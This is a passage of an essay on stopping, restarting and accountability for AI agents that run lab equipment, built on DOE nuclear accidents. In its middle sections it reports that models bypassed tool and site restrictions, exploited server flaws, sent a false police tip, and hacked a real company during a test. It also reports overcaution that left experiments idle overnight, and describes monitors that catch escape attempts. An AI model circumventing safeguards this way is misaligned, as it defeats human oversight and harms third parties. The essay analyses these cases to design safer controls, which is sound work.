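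At 11:01 an operator opened the first container and found the plate wrapped in many layers of plastic and tape. The instructions had no step for removing a wrapping, and the board concluded that the crew should have stopped again. One operator remembered asking what to do if they had a fire or found a powder, and the supervisor replying that this was "not a valid question". The supervisor did not remember the exchange. At 11:04 the operator at the hood cut the plastic and turned the plate over, and black powder fell out.

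The steel jacket had failed decades earlier. Air and moisture had reached the metal and turned some of it into oxide and hydride:

Pu + 2 H₂O → PuO₂ + 2 H₂

Pu + H₂ → PuH₂

These compounds easily form fine airborne particles, and plutonium is especially dangerous when people inhale it.

The crew stayed in the room for nearly four minutes. They took a sample of the powder, and it sent the meter off its scale. At 11:06 the supervisor signalled everyone to stop work, but then went with two technicians to check another monitor, which was known for false alarms. People began to leave only when an air monitor alarmed at 11:07. The release contaminated 16 workers. The stop-work order came after the powder had escaped and did not get anyone out of the contaminated air.

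After taking the sample, someone quickly closed the container to keep the powder in, but this probably made things worse. The board tested a similar container and confirmed that shutting the lid could force out air and any powder floating in it.

The crew's radiation permit also set no contamination level inside the hood that would void the permit and force the crew to stop. It had such a limit only for the cart that carried the containers. In April a DOE representative had found the same gap in another permit at the complex. If contamination inside the hood exceeded 2,000 alpha disintegrations a minute per 100 square centimetres, the crew only had to consult radiation specialists. The sample later measured 5.5 million, 2,750 times that level.

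The board said the crew had been right to stop when they saw the labels, but it faulted the decision to restart. It identified as one root cause that nothing required the supervisor and manager to consult anyone else, so the decision to cut the wrapping rested on a single judgment. The manager had not taken the training on plutonium hazards. A log of suspect fuel plates was in the building, but neither the crew nor their managers knew what it was for. The chairman of the site's safety review committee had also warned management about the plates in 2009, in a paper based on his own experience with them.

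An agent could easily repeat this exchange. It might notice an odd label, stop, and ask its user whether to continue, and the user might reply "yes" from a phone without seeing the label. The agent should send its question, with a photograph of the label and the relevant part of the hazard analysis, to someone who can interpret both. That person may not be the one waiting for the result.

### The photograph at Los Alamos

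Three months earlier, a researcher at Los Alamos wanted photographs of some newly cast plutonium. The eight pieces were in canisters at two locations inside a glovebox. A colleague who was authorized to use that glovebox planned to hold up each piece for the camera. On 11 August 2011, the photographer became available while the colleague was on a late lunch break, and the researcher started without her. He had a general certificate for handling such material but was not authorized to work in that glovebox.

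He saw the limits posted on the glovebox but did not read them. He took the pieces out of their canisters, put all eight together, and propped some of them up on a metal bar meant to keep the two locations apart. Each of these steps broke a control against criticality, which is a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Whether one starts depends on the amount of plutonium, its shape and spacing, and what surrounds it. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2011) described the pieces as plutonium metal rods and called the event "troubling".

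The colleague arrived at about 2:15 p.m. and recognized the problem. She asked him to put the pieces back while she notified her supervisor, and he did. This was against the facility's procedure, although it seems the obvious thing to do. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Management Concern* (2011), the official occurrence report, they should have paused, made no attempt to recover, moved at least 15 feet away, warned others, controlled access to the area, notified supervisors and the operations centre, and waited for instructions.

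The rule exists because reaching in can bring the plutonium closer to a chain reaction. Hands contain a lot of water, which slows neutrons and reflects some of them back into the metal, and a slip could bring two pieces closer together. The person moving them would also be at arm's length if a burst of radiation occurred. Radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance, so someone 15 feet away would receive about 1/56 of the dose at 2 feet, before allowing for any shielding.

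No chain reaction occurred, and specialists later found that the material was safely back in place. The Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017) calls the event a near-disaster, but it's hard to judge whether that is fair because the occurrence report does not estimate how close the pieces came to a chain reaction. Moving them was still a poor decision, because neither person had the calculations to know that it would be safe.

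The pause was also incomplete. Some people in the room, including a technician who had been sitting at a computer terminal near the glovebox the whole time, learned about the problem only when managers arrived 20 to 30 minutes later. The supervisor told the colleague to let a casting operation in the same room finish, and two people stayed to complete it. The procedure called for a pause in work but did not specify whether this applied to one storage location, the glovebox or the whole room.

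A laboratory with several agents needs to decide beforehand how much a stop should cover. If one agent detects a flask foaming and only that agent is stopped, another could still deliver more reagent to the same hood. Stopping every instrument in the building would be excessive. A sensible default is to stop everything that shares the space, materials or utilities, such as cooling water, unless stopping a particular device would create a hazard.

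The restart at Los Alamos was handled much better than the one in Idaho. Only a recovery team with a criticality specialist and a representative of the facility's operations director could clear the glovebox. The specialists took about an hour to arrive, partly because they didn't know where their vehicle was parked in a three-storey garage. They checked the material before reopening the room, and the glovebox stayed out of service until after a formal review.

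### Why people carry on

The crews in both accidents had the authority to stop but could have used it better. In Idaho, rank seems to have mattered. The crew accepted a decision from two people above them, and by one account the supervisor dismissed a question that turned out to be the right one. An instruction to work "as directed by the Shift Supervisor" also made it harder to tell when they had left the approved procedure.

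Lack of knowledge mattered too. The Idaho crew did not realize that visible plutonium powder meant they should leave at once, and neither the researcher nor his colleague at Los Alamos had ever responded to a criticality problem. Permission to stop is not much use to someone who doesn't recognize the danger, or who recognizes it but has never practised responding.

Schedule pressure can't explain the Los Alamos photograph, because the pieces were due to stay in the glovebox for at least another month and the researcher could have waited for his colleague. It better explains some of the earlier failures at WIPP and Los Alamos, where staff put off monitor tests that might have halted disposal and supervisors treated foam and smoke as a source of delay.

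Financial incentives may also make a contractor less willing to stop work. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Repeated radiation warnings go unheeded at sensitive Idaho nuclear plant*, the Idaho contractor received $17.1 million in the year of the accident, 92% of the profit available under its contract. DOE withheld $500,000 the next year over radiation events, then gave it back. These payments are evidence about the company's incentives, but they don't show that anyone at the hood was thinking about profit.

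Accident reports are poor evidence about fear of reprisal, because someone who was afraid to object may also be afraid to admit that to investigators. They also leave out the jobs where someone stopped work and no accident followed. A few accidents can suggest why people carry on, but not how common each reason is.

Stopping also achieves little if the underlying problem isn't fixed. On 5 October 2011, people at another facility in the same Idaho complex kept working after a radiation meter went off scale. In response, the contractor stopped all work at the complex that required monitoring of workers' hands and other extremities, then let jobs resume after reviewing their permits. A month later, the ZPPR crew was working under a permit that set no limit for stopping work inside the hood.

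### Will an agent stop itself?

In the Genentech trial, researchers had Claude automate a standard test for the amount of protein in a sample. The test used a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader in sequence, and Claude had to find the best speed for drawing up and dispensing liquids. According to noze, Claude settled on about 140 microlitres a second for water and 10 for a viscous protein solution, which Genentech's specialists considered reasonable. It also recovered without help when the machine failed to pick up a pipette tip or detect a liquid.

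When bubbles caused an error, Claude retried in the same well and made the bubbles worse. After researchers explained that the fault was physical, Claude moved to a clean well and mixed less for the rest of the run. The lesson became part of a reusable set of instructions for handling liquids.

Retrying is reasonable when the machine misses a pipette tip. But bubbles distort the volume it draws up and cause false readings from its liquid-level sensors, so each attempt made the evidence less reliable. In a protein test this wastes a sample, but the same habit could cause a fire if an agent kept adding reagent in response to a weak reaction.

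According to noze, QuEra found that Claude could not diagnose hardware faults because it understood the equipment through its software. Yet Claude was so cautious about risky steps that some experiments sat idle overnight. An agent may therefore stop too often for risks it recognizes and fail to stop for ones it doesn't.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes failures on websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web-fetching tool. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

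Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on random web pages when it submitted an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through a police tip form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The radiation permit in Idaho had the same kind of gap, since it covered contamination on the cart but set no stopping limit for the hood.

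Models sometimes stop themselves. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a research model that could not reach the fictional target of a hacking exercise. It scanned about 9,000 real targets and broke into one company's application. During part of the test, it detected that it was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise and ended its attack. This is encouraging, but a careful person would have stopped when they couldn't reach the intended target.

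These incidents are weak evidence about how often an agent in a laboratory would fail to stop, because Anthropic was describing problems it had found and none involved laboratory equipment. Still, a model that treats restrictions as obstacles to get around would be dangerous in a laboratory. If an interlock blocked it from heating a flask, it might look for a second heater on the network. When a safety control blocks an action, the agent should stop trying rather than look for another way to do it.

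### Can anyone stop the agent?

After the July hacking incidents, Anthropic built a stop that works from outside the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It blocks any flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company also cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations after the cases it reported in October. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic will restore access only after confirming that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

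Blocking an agent's action and ending its task is usually enough on a computer, but in a laboratory it may leave a heater on. An agent can also write a script and leave the instruments to run it. Shutting down the agent would then leave the script running and remove the part of the system that might have detected a problem. A laboratory's stop button therefore has to act on the instruments themselves, cancel any running script, and bring each device to its safe state.

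The stop should also work without the agent's cooperation. According to elmerdata.ai, QuEra says its emergency stops act at the hardware interface, independently of the model. The Carnegie Mellon team confirmed that its system would not begin an experiment while an emergency stop was active. That test is useful, but it is easier to pass than one where someone presses the button while a robot arm is moving or a liquid is halfway between two containers. A laboratory should run both tests, with water in place of the real liquids.

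Anyone in the room, including a visitor or a cleaner, should be able to press the stop button without first working out whose experiment it is. Monitoring software and other agents should be able to trigger the same stop but not cancel it.

Unattended work needs an automatic stop, because a stop button does not help if nobody is nearby to press it. Suppose the chemist's ethanol has reached its upper limit of 70 °C and a faulty heater keeps warming it by 2 °C a minute. It will boil in about four minutes. Someone who lives 15 minutes away might come in after a text message and deal with the result, but would arrive too late to prevent the boiling. A timer in the hotplate could prevent it by cutting the heat unless the monitoring system confirms every ten seconds that all is well. The heat would then also go off if the network, the computer or the monitoring software failed.

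### Weighing the cost of a pause

An agent that stopped at every slight irregularity would get little done. A simple rule is to stop when the expected harm from continuing is greater than the cost of pausing:

p × C > K

Here p is the chance that continuing will cause harm that a pause would prevent, C is the cost of that harm, and K is the cost of the pause. If a fire in the chemist's hood would cost $500,000 and a pause would cost $200 in lost time and materials, she should stop whenever p is greater than K ÷ C, which is 200 ÷ 500,000, or 1 in 2,500.

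The difficulty is estimating p. Suppose the ethanol is warmer than the heater setting can explain. The cause might be a software fault, such as a wrong unit, in which case the chance of a fire is perhaps 1 in 100,000. Or it might be physical, such as an unexpected reaction, and the chance is 1 in 20. If a chemist thinks there is a 30% chance of a physical cause, the overall chance of a fire is:

0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.015

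The expected loss is about $7,500, so she should clearly stop. Now suppose that an agent, like Claude at Genentech, is nearly sure that the fault is in the software, and gives a physical cause only a 0.1% chance:

0.001 × 0.05 + 0.999 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00006

The agent calculates an expected loss of about $30, so it continues. Its 0.1% estimate is wrong because it understands physical faults poorly. Asking it to calculate more carefully would not help, since it pplied the rule and did the arithmetic correctly.

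The laboratory can't easily check the agent's estimates against experience. To show with 95% confidence that a condition leads to a fire in fewer than 1 in 2,500 cases, it would need about 7,500 similar cases in a row without a fire. Few laboratories will ever have that many, and an unfamiliar reaction has no record.

People can also use the wrong probability. ZPPR's safety documents rated the failure of a fuel plate as extremely unlikely, at 2 in 100,000. At that probability, even a $10 million accident would have an expected cost of only $200, and hardly any pause would seem worthwhile. The board found that failures were more common than that. The figure also described fuel plates in general, while the crew had a label identifying this one as swollen.

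The laboratory can fix this by setting a minimum value of p for certain warning signs. The agent may raise p if it sees further danger, but it can't lower p below the minimum. If a chemist sets the minimum for unexplained heat at 1 in 100, the expected loss is at least $5,000 and the agent always stops. In practice, the laboratory can skip the calculation and make unexplained heat a fixed trigger for stopping.

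Fixed triggers will cause false alarms, but the laboratory can afford many of them. If each pause costs $200, it could pause 2,500 times for each $500,000 fire it prevents and still break even. People will probably lose patience before then, so if a trigger stops work every day for no good reason, the laboratory should fix the sensor or narrow the trigger.

### Fixed triggers and permission to restart

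These triggers would suit most chemistry benches. In each case the agent also alerts people nearby and records what it saw.

| Trigger | Agent's response | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected gas, heat, colour or foam | Turn off the heat and add nothing; keep cooling, stirring and sensors running unless the hazard analysis calls for something else | A chemist who can explain the observation and has checked it against the hazard analysis |
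| A step fails again after one retry | Leave the sample where it is and put the instrument on hold | An operator who has looked at the equipment and the sample |
| A sensor gives no reading, or two sensors disagree | Go to the safe state planned for work without that sensor | The person in charge, after someone has repaired and tested the sensor |
| A safety control blocks a command | Do not look for another route | The person responsible for that limit |
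| A label, container or material that the permit doesn't describe | Do not open, move or mix it | A specialist in the hazard, plus a second person with no stake in the result |
| Someone presses the stop button | Nothing; the control system makes every affected device safe | The person in charge, after talking with whoever pressed it |

An event is unexpected if the hazard analysis doesn't mention it. Foam is common in protein solutions, so after the first incident at Genentech a scientist could have added it to the analysis, with a clean well and gentler mixing as the approved response. The agent could then handle foam in that test on its own, but it would still have to stop if ethanol foamed.

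Only a person should be able to restart an agent's work after a halt, and that person needs to know why the problem occurred. If nobody can find the cause, the work should resume only with a new hazard analysis that allows for the uncertainty. Anyone who objects should be able to have the decision reviewed by someone senior who isn't responsible for the schedule. At ZPPR, the technician who questioned the restart could only ask whether the manager had approved it.

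The named person may take a long time to arrive, as the specialists at Los Alamos did, so each safe state has to stay safe for at least that long. For overnight work, it should last until morning. If the chemist can't find a safe state that lasts long enough, the agent shouldn't run the experiment unless a qualified person is in the building.

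## Reporting incidents and answering for what an agent did

After an accident, the laboratory has to find out what went wrong and warn others who could have the same problem. This is feedback, the fifth function of ISM. The Department of Energy's *Accident Investigations* (2025), an order for the department's Office of Nuclear Energy, describes the goal as an organization that keeps monitoring its performance and learns from near misses as well as accidents.

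Suppose the chemist's agent asks for 70 °C, but a new version of the hotplate's driver converts the figure to Fahrenheit and sends 158 to the hotplate, which works in Celsius. The ethanol boils over and its vapour catches fire. A colleague puts the fire out within a few minutes but burns a hand on the hotplate.

### What a laboratory must report, and how fast

The main rules are in the Department of Energy's *Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2017), an order that binds contractors whose contracts include it. Berkeley Lab applies it in its safety manual, while Fermilab's contract dropped it in August 2026. The order's ten groups of criteria cover matters such as injuries, fires, environmental releases and nuclear safety. The contractor has two hours from discovering an event to assign it a level, and the other deadlines are counted from that decision.

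| Level | Examples | First notice to DOE | Written report |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | A death; a burn or shock from a hazardous energy source | Within 2 hours | By the end of the second business day, with a final report within 60 days |
| Low | A broken arm; exposure to a chemical above the legal limit | Within 2 hours | Within 10 business days |
| Informational | A near miss; a small fire in a nuclear facility | By the end of the next business day | Within 10 business days |

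The first notice goes to the person DOE has assigned to monitor the facility, who must also approve or reject the final report on a high-level event. Contractors file reports in a shared database, and DOE posts the final versions for the public.

The hotplate fire might not count as a reportable fire. In an ordinary building, a fire qualifies if it sets off an automatic suppression system, takes emergency crews more than ten minutes to put out, or disrupts normal operations for more than four hours. But the burned hand is a high-level event because the order covers any unexpected contact with a hazardous energy source, including high temperature, so DOE should hear about it within four hours of discovery.

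If nobody had touched the hotplate, the event might have been a near miss. Under the order, an event is a near miss only if something unexpected physically happens and luck, rather than a barrier, is the main reason nobody was hurt. If a cut-off had stopped the heating, the event would not qualify. This keeps routine interlock trips out of the database, but a cut-off that trips every week because an agent repeatedly requests too much heat is a useful warning. A manager can still report those trips as a safety concern, and the laboratory should log every blocked command either way.

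DOE's program offices may also let contractors keep informational reports in local systems, so other laboratories may never learn of a near miss. The two-hour deadline for assigning a level to an event starts only when facility staff become aware of it. If an agent records foam at midnight and nobody reads the entry until 8 a.m., the laboratory has until 10 a.m. to assign a level. It would be better to send the agent's alert straight to a person and treat the event as discovered at that point.

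The rules are looser for facilities under the Office of Nuclear Energy, which has used its own order since August 2025. The Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2025) has seven groups of criteria, but none for near misses or general safety concerns. It also gives two different deadlines for the final report, 90 days in a table and 60 days in the text.

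Reporting also depends on what happens to those who report. DOE's *Operating Experience Summary* (2015) on the WIPP release describes a survey done at the site before the accident. The survey found that DOE had made under-reporting worse by counting occurrence reports against contractors when it evaluated bids and decided fees. A laboratory that judged its AI team by the number of incidents the team reported would probably get fewer reports, whether or not there were fewer incidents.

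### When DOE appoints an investigation board

*DOE Accident Prevention and Investigation Program Update* (Staffo, 2019) lists the criteria for a federal investigation board, which include a death, a hospital stay of more than five days, three or more employees losing workdays, and damage or cleanup costing at least $2.5 million. Radiation and chemical releases have separate thresholds, and the Secretary of Energy can call for a board after any accident. For the Office of Nuclear Energy, the damage threshold is now $20 million.

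That office's boards have a chairperson and three to six other members, all federal employees. None may be in the management chain responsible for the facility, and the chairperson must come from a different duty station. A member who disagrees can add a minority opinion to the report.

A burned hand and $500,000 of fire damage would not meet these thresholds, so the laboratory would normally investigate the hotplate accident itself. Laboratories will probably investigate most early accidents with agents themselves, even though they chose to use the agents and may not want to find fault with that decision. Staffo describes a contractor-led review for smaller events, based on the idea that such events can reveal the organizational problems behind major accidents. The laboratory needs evidence that outsiders can check for such a review to be credible.

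### What happened to the lesson of 2014

In June 2015, the Department of Energy (DOE) told its sites to look for waste like that in drum 68660. Its *Evaluation of Nitrate-Bearing Transuranic Waste Streams* (2015) covered plutonium-contaminated waste that contained nitrates and had not yet gone to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP). Sites had to check their records for organic absorbents or neutralizers and make sure the waste could no longer ignite or act as an oxidizer. DOE recommended finishing within 90 days.

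Except for Los Alamos, every site that replied concluded that its waste did not pose a similar hazard. The Department of Energy (2016) reported that specialists agreed with these conclusions but found mistakes in some of the reasoning. Some sites assumed that neutralizing a waste stopped it from being an oxidizer. Others relied on a vendor's claims or on years of storage without trouble. The same reasoning could have led a site to wrongly conclude that a different waste was safe.

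The Idaho drums that burst in 2018 contained a different waste. Their heat came from uranium metal, and the site's absorbent was Oil-Dri, a clay product. The lesson was too narrow as a chemical warning, so staff could have correctly answered DOE's 2015 questions about drum 10595963 and still accepted the drum.

The accident board's findings on WIPP had been much broader, and several of the management failures recurred in Idaho. The Idaho Cleanup Project investigators listed ineffective use of the 2014 lessons as a contributing cause. They found that the site's 2015 evaluations had missed problems with safety culture and change control. For example, the contractors added the catch-all waste code SD-176 to the work by amending an agreement between them, and such agreements were exempt from the unreviewed safety question process.

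Before the accident, DOE had also issued broader requirements. These dated from July 2017 and called for a list of all the chemicals used in a waste stream and a check of each container's records. The Idaho contractor had not put them into practice by January 2018 and asked DOE what to do. In March, DOE agreed that the contractor could continue with its existing processes, which limited the effect on cleanup deadlines. The drums burst a month later. The requirements dealt largely with oxidizing chemicals, so they might not have caught the uranium. Still, DOE and the contractor had postponed a wider check, so the problem was not only that the existing checks were too narrow.

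After the Idaho accident, the Department of Energy issued a safety alert in May 2019 and *Over-Pressurized Drum Event Involving Reactive Materials and Flammable Gases in Radioactive Waste* (2019) that September, both covering all types of radioactive waste. Sites had to identify drums that might contain metal carbides and drums whose contents were uncertain. The alert came 13 months after the accident and followed an inquiry from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. It let sites use existing information instead of taking new samples, which was practical, but missing information had been much of the problem in Idaho.

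The Idaho contractor's own plan listed 71 corrective actions, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. With so many, the contractor could easily complete the simple ones and lose sight of the few that matter most.

A laboratory will have the same difficulty when it writes lessons into an agent's instructions. "Never mix wheat litter with nitrates" is easy for software to enforce but doesn't help with uranium. "Do not combine materials until someone has checked how they react" covers both accidents but is harder to enforce. The laboratory needs both rules, and it should test the general one on a different kind of accident. An agent that only searched old reports for similar materials would probably not have connected the wheat litter with the uranium in Idaho.

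### The records an investigator would need

DOE contractors must preserve and document an accident scene to the extent they control it. When an agent is involved, part of the scene is digital and can disappear quickly, for example when a log is overwritten or a developer updates the model. The agent may also disturb physical evidence by continuing to tidy the bench. The Carnegie Mellon agent threw away a plate and started again, which would destroy evidence after an accident. Once the equipment is safe, the control software should stop the agent from moving or deleting anything.

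| Record | What it could show about the hotplate fire |
|---|---|
| The hotplate's own log, stored where the agent can't edit it | The hotplate received a setting of 158 |
| The agent's commands and the replies it received | The agent asked for 70 |
| Prompts, standing instructions and any files the agent read | Whether someone had told it to ignore temperature warnings |
| Versions of the model, driver and control software, with dates | The driver had changed that week |
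| The permit, approvals and amendments, with names and times | Who released the work, and whether they knew about the new driver |
| Lot numbers, barcodes and weights of materials | The flask held ethanol, not ether |
| Sensor readings and video | When the liquid passed 70 °C, and whether the agent had that reading |

The hotplate needs a log separate from the agent's. The agent would honestly record a command for 70 °C, but that record would be wrong, and an investigator who had nothing else might blame the hotplate. The difference between the two logs points to the driver as the source of the error. All the devices also need synchronized clocks to show whether a warning came before or after a command.

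A replay can test the explanation. Investigators could send the recorded commands through the same driver to a hotplate holding a pan of water, and the setting should come out as 158 every time. The agent's decisions, such as its failure to react as the liquid warmed, are harder to replay because a model's output usually varies between runs. One replay without the mistake is therefore weak evidence. If the model makes the mistake in 10% of runs, it will make no mistake in any of 20 replays about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). For a mistake that occurs in 1% of runs, investigators would need 299 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

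Investigators also need the exact model the agent used. The Office of Nuclear Energy's order refers to a retention period of 75 years for investigation records, and a developer is unlikely to keep an old model running for that long. The laboratory's contract should at least require the developer to keep the model available until the investigation closes.

### Why an agent's explanation is testimony

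An investigator can ask the agent why it kept heating, and the answer may be useful. But the model generates that answer after the event, as it does any other text, without a record of the computation that led to the command. In a new session, it may have only the transcript to go on. It can give a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the original decision.

Reasoning the agent wrote before it acted is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterward, because nobody yet knew how the experiment would end. It can still be incomplete: in published experiments, models have used a hint that researchers planted in a question but did not mention it in their written reasoning.

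People's accounts have similar weaknesses. After the ZPPR accident, the supervisor did not remember the operator's question about powder. Investigators still interviewed both, but used video to establish the timeline. Investigators should treat an agent's account the same way. If the agent reports that the thermometer never went above 69 °C, someone should check the sensor log.

Investigators can put the same question, in different words, to many identical copies of an agent, which they can't do with a person. If the answers change with the wording, investigators have reason to doubt them, but agreement is only weak support because the copies share the same blind spots. An agent could also save time by drafting the incident report from the logs, but a person should work out the cause.

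### What state laws and shared databases cover

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The usual deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California shortens it to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's definitions largely follow California's, which cover four kinds of incident:

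- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a few listed kinds of conduct.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

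Only loss of control could plausibly apply to a bench accident. The hotplate fire would probably not qualify, because the agent stayed within its permit and the error came from the driver. If an interlock had blocked the agent and the agent had then found a second heater and burned someone, the case for reporting would be much stronger. Even then, lawyers could argue about whether getting around one interlock amounts to loss of control.

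The duty to report falls on the model's developer, not on the laboratory or the company that connected the equipment. A developer may never learn that a customer's hotplate caught fire. California also lets members of the public submit reports, so a laboratory could report an incident itself. Still, these laws are aimed at catastrophes, so a laboratory can't rely on them to collect reports of the minor accidents it could learn most from.

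There appears to be no shared database dedicated to accidents in AI-run laboratories. DOE's occurrence database would include some of these accidents, but its ten groups have no category for AI control, so they could be hard to find. Public AI incident databases rely heavily on news coverage, so they would probably miss a small fire in a fume hood. *Safe-SDL* includes a useful list of incidents, but it is a design paper, not a reporting system.

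Anthropic has promised to release findings from the research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, as part of its guidance on deploying the standard safely, when it makes the standard open source. It has given no date, and its announcement does not mention an incident reporting system. Anthropic has been fairly open about failures so far, including the foaming samples at Genentech and, in October 2026, its models' unintended actions on websites. But a developer's summary of a trial cannot replace a running list of accidents and near misses that is detailed enough for other laboratories to check their own equipment.

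Such a list could start small. Each entry would need to record the device, the driver and model versions, the command, what happened, and what stopped it from getting worse. Laboratories should be able to report without revealing their names to competitors, and customers should not treat a high number of reports as proof of a bad product.

### Who answers for the agent

Answering for an accident means explaining why it happened and making sure someone fixes the cause. This differs from blame and from legal liability, which a court may divide among several parties. Four parties could reasonably answer for what an agent does.

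The scientist chose the task, knows the chemistry and signed the permit. She is also the most likely to notice a bottle of ether beside the hotplate. But she can't inspect the agent's model, and she may not know that someone has updated the driver software. If a faulty driver caused an accident and she alone were held responsible, the laboratory could discipline her and leave the driver in use.

**The integrator**, who connects the agent to the equipment, wrote or installed the driver. In the hotplate accident, the integrator made the error and is best placed to correct it. Other accidents could start with a missing safety limit or a bad conversion between two centrifuges. But an integrator usually doesn't know what will be in the flask.

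**The model developer** trained the agent and can see failures across many customers. If a model tends to work around interlocks, only the developer can fix that in the model itself, and every laboratory using the model is at risk until it does. But the developer did not authorize the experiment and cannot observe the laboratory.

**The laboratory** decided to use an agent, chose the integrator, set the agent's limits and can withdraw its permission. It is the only party that can see the chemistry, the equipment and the people nearby together. The main argument against holding it accountable is that it depends on information that the developer and the integrator may not share.

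DOE's principle of line management responsibility suggests that the laboratory should answer for what an agent did. Under the reporting order, the contractor must comply "regardless of the performer of the work" and must pass the requirements on to its subcontractors. This wording fits an agent well, though DOE wrote it with people and companies in mind. The order also defines a facility manager as someone with direct responsibility for operating a facility, including the authority to order physical changes to it. Neither an agent nor its developer has that authority.

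The line manager who approved the agent's use for an activity should therefore answer for what the agent does in it, and the permit should name that manager alongside the scientist. After the hotplate fire, the manager would have to explain why nobody had tested the new driver and why the hotplate had no working cut-off. The scientist would answer to the manager for her part, such as whether she checked the hood that morning.

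The manager can do this only if the outside companies cooperate. Before an agent uses any equipment, the laboratory should have contracts that require the integrator and developer to announce every change, hand over their logs after an accident, and warn the laboratory when the same fault appears elsewhere. If a developer won't agree to these terms, the manager should keep its model away from equipment that could hurt someone.

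## Does the comparison between human crews and AI agents hold?

The permits, interlocks and stopping rules proposed so far all assume that lessons from human crews apply to AI agents. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The accidents came from flaws in how people planned and checked the work.
2. AI agents face the same flaws.
3. DOE's controls reduce those flaws or the harm they cause.
4. Laboratories can apply the controls to agents.

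Each of the four premises is open to a serious objection. The claim that DOE's controls work has the least evidence, even though the other three matter little without it.

### Did poor planning cause the accidents?

DOE's investigators blamed the 2014 drum breach mainly on poor management at Los Alamos and in DOE's own offices. Ialenti (2021) argues in *Drum breach*, based on 68 interviews, that the investigators overlooked the schedule and the financial incentives behind it. The company that ran Los Alamos stood to earn large bonuses for shipping its waste on time. In the 2012 fiscal year, the laboratory made 230 shipments against a target of 184. Interviewees described a supervisor who answered worried crew members with "You're not a chemist, get back to work!" One worker who raised safety concerns was told that plenty of other people would love the job.

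DOE's accident board had to leave wider problems in the department and its contractors out of its analysis, so it could not easily investigate any of this. The interviews are less reliable because they took place at least three years later and some of the people involved had reason to blame somebody else. But schedule pressure and poor planning can both explain the accident, because pressure made reviewers hurry and a hurried review let the wrong absorbent through. The managers who set an AI agent's deadlines and approve its permits may also earn bonuses, even though the agent does not.

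A more general objection is that investigators study only failures. In *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, Dekker and Pitzer (2015) point out that people also depart from procedures on jobs that end well. Suppose a laboratory does 10,000 jobs, 8,000 of them with incomplete paperwork. Ten jobs end in accidents, including eight with incomplete paperwork. The accident rate is 1 in 1,000 whether or not the paperwork was complete, but someone who read only the ten accident reports would find incomplete paperwork in 80% of them and might well blame it.

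GAO's *Nuclear And Worker Safety* (2007) counted nearly 60 serious accidents or near misses at the three weapons laboratories since 2000. It drew on almost 100 earlier reports to trace the laboratories' safety problems to lax attitudes toward procedures, failure to correct known problems, and weak federal oversight. The agreement among so many reports is striking, but the reviewers were mostly looking for faults, and nobody had a matching set of uneventful jobs for comparison.

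But the main findings about the drum and the substation don't depend on counting. Chemistry explains why mixing wheat with nitrates was dangerous and mixing zeolite with them would not have been, and a voltage test would have shown that cubicle 17 was live. So the premise is sound for specific missing checks. It is weaker for findings about "safety culture", which investigators seldom measure at places where nothing has gone wrong.

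### Would an agent make the same mistakes?

Agents don't get tired at the end of a shift, and they can read every procedure in a laboratory, which might have helped at Los Alamos. According to Ialenti, the revised glovebox procedure there called for "an organic absorbent (Kitty Litter/Zeolite® absorbent)", which contradicts itself because zeolite is a mineral. A colleague recalled that the specialist in Carlsbad who handled such revisions had more than 150 of them on his desk, and that nobody had marked this one as important. A language model could have read them all in a few minutes and would probably have flagged the contradiction.

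But a subcontractor in Carlsbad did notice the error in the procedure. He raised it with his superiors, who passed the question to DOE's field office. He was told it was just a typo, which he took to mean that the crews knew they needed an inorganic absorbent, and the text was left uncorrected. An agent that asked the same question and accepted the same answer would have done no better. The subcontractor had no way to put the procedure on hold until someone corrected it, and a laboratory would have to give an agent that power deliberately.

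Fear of reprisal can keep human crew members quiet. An agent has one less reason to keep quiet, because nobody can threaten to dismiss it. However, language models are known to give way when a user insists, so being told to "get back to work" might silence an agent too.

Agents also bring problems of their own because they share errors with other copies of the same model and can act fast enough to repeat a mistake many times before its effects appear. A robot that filled one drum every ten minutes, day and night, would have packed about 10,000 in the 70 days before drum 68660 burst. The slow pace of manual work limited how many bad drums there were to find afterwards, though it was never meant as a safety control.

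Agents therefore share with human crews the flaws that come from documents and organizations, but only some of the flaws that come from people. In most of the accidents described so far, the flaws in documents and organizations were enough to cause trouble.

### Does Integrated Safety Management work?

Los Alamos was a leader in adopting ISM in the mid-1990s and still had it when it packed the drum. The laboratory didn't follow ISM, but if every accident is explained that way, no accident can count as evidence against the system. A fairer test is whether sites with ISM have fewer serious accidents than they would have had without it.

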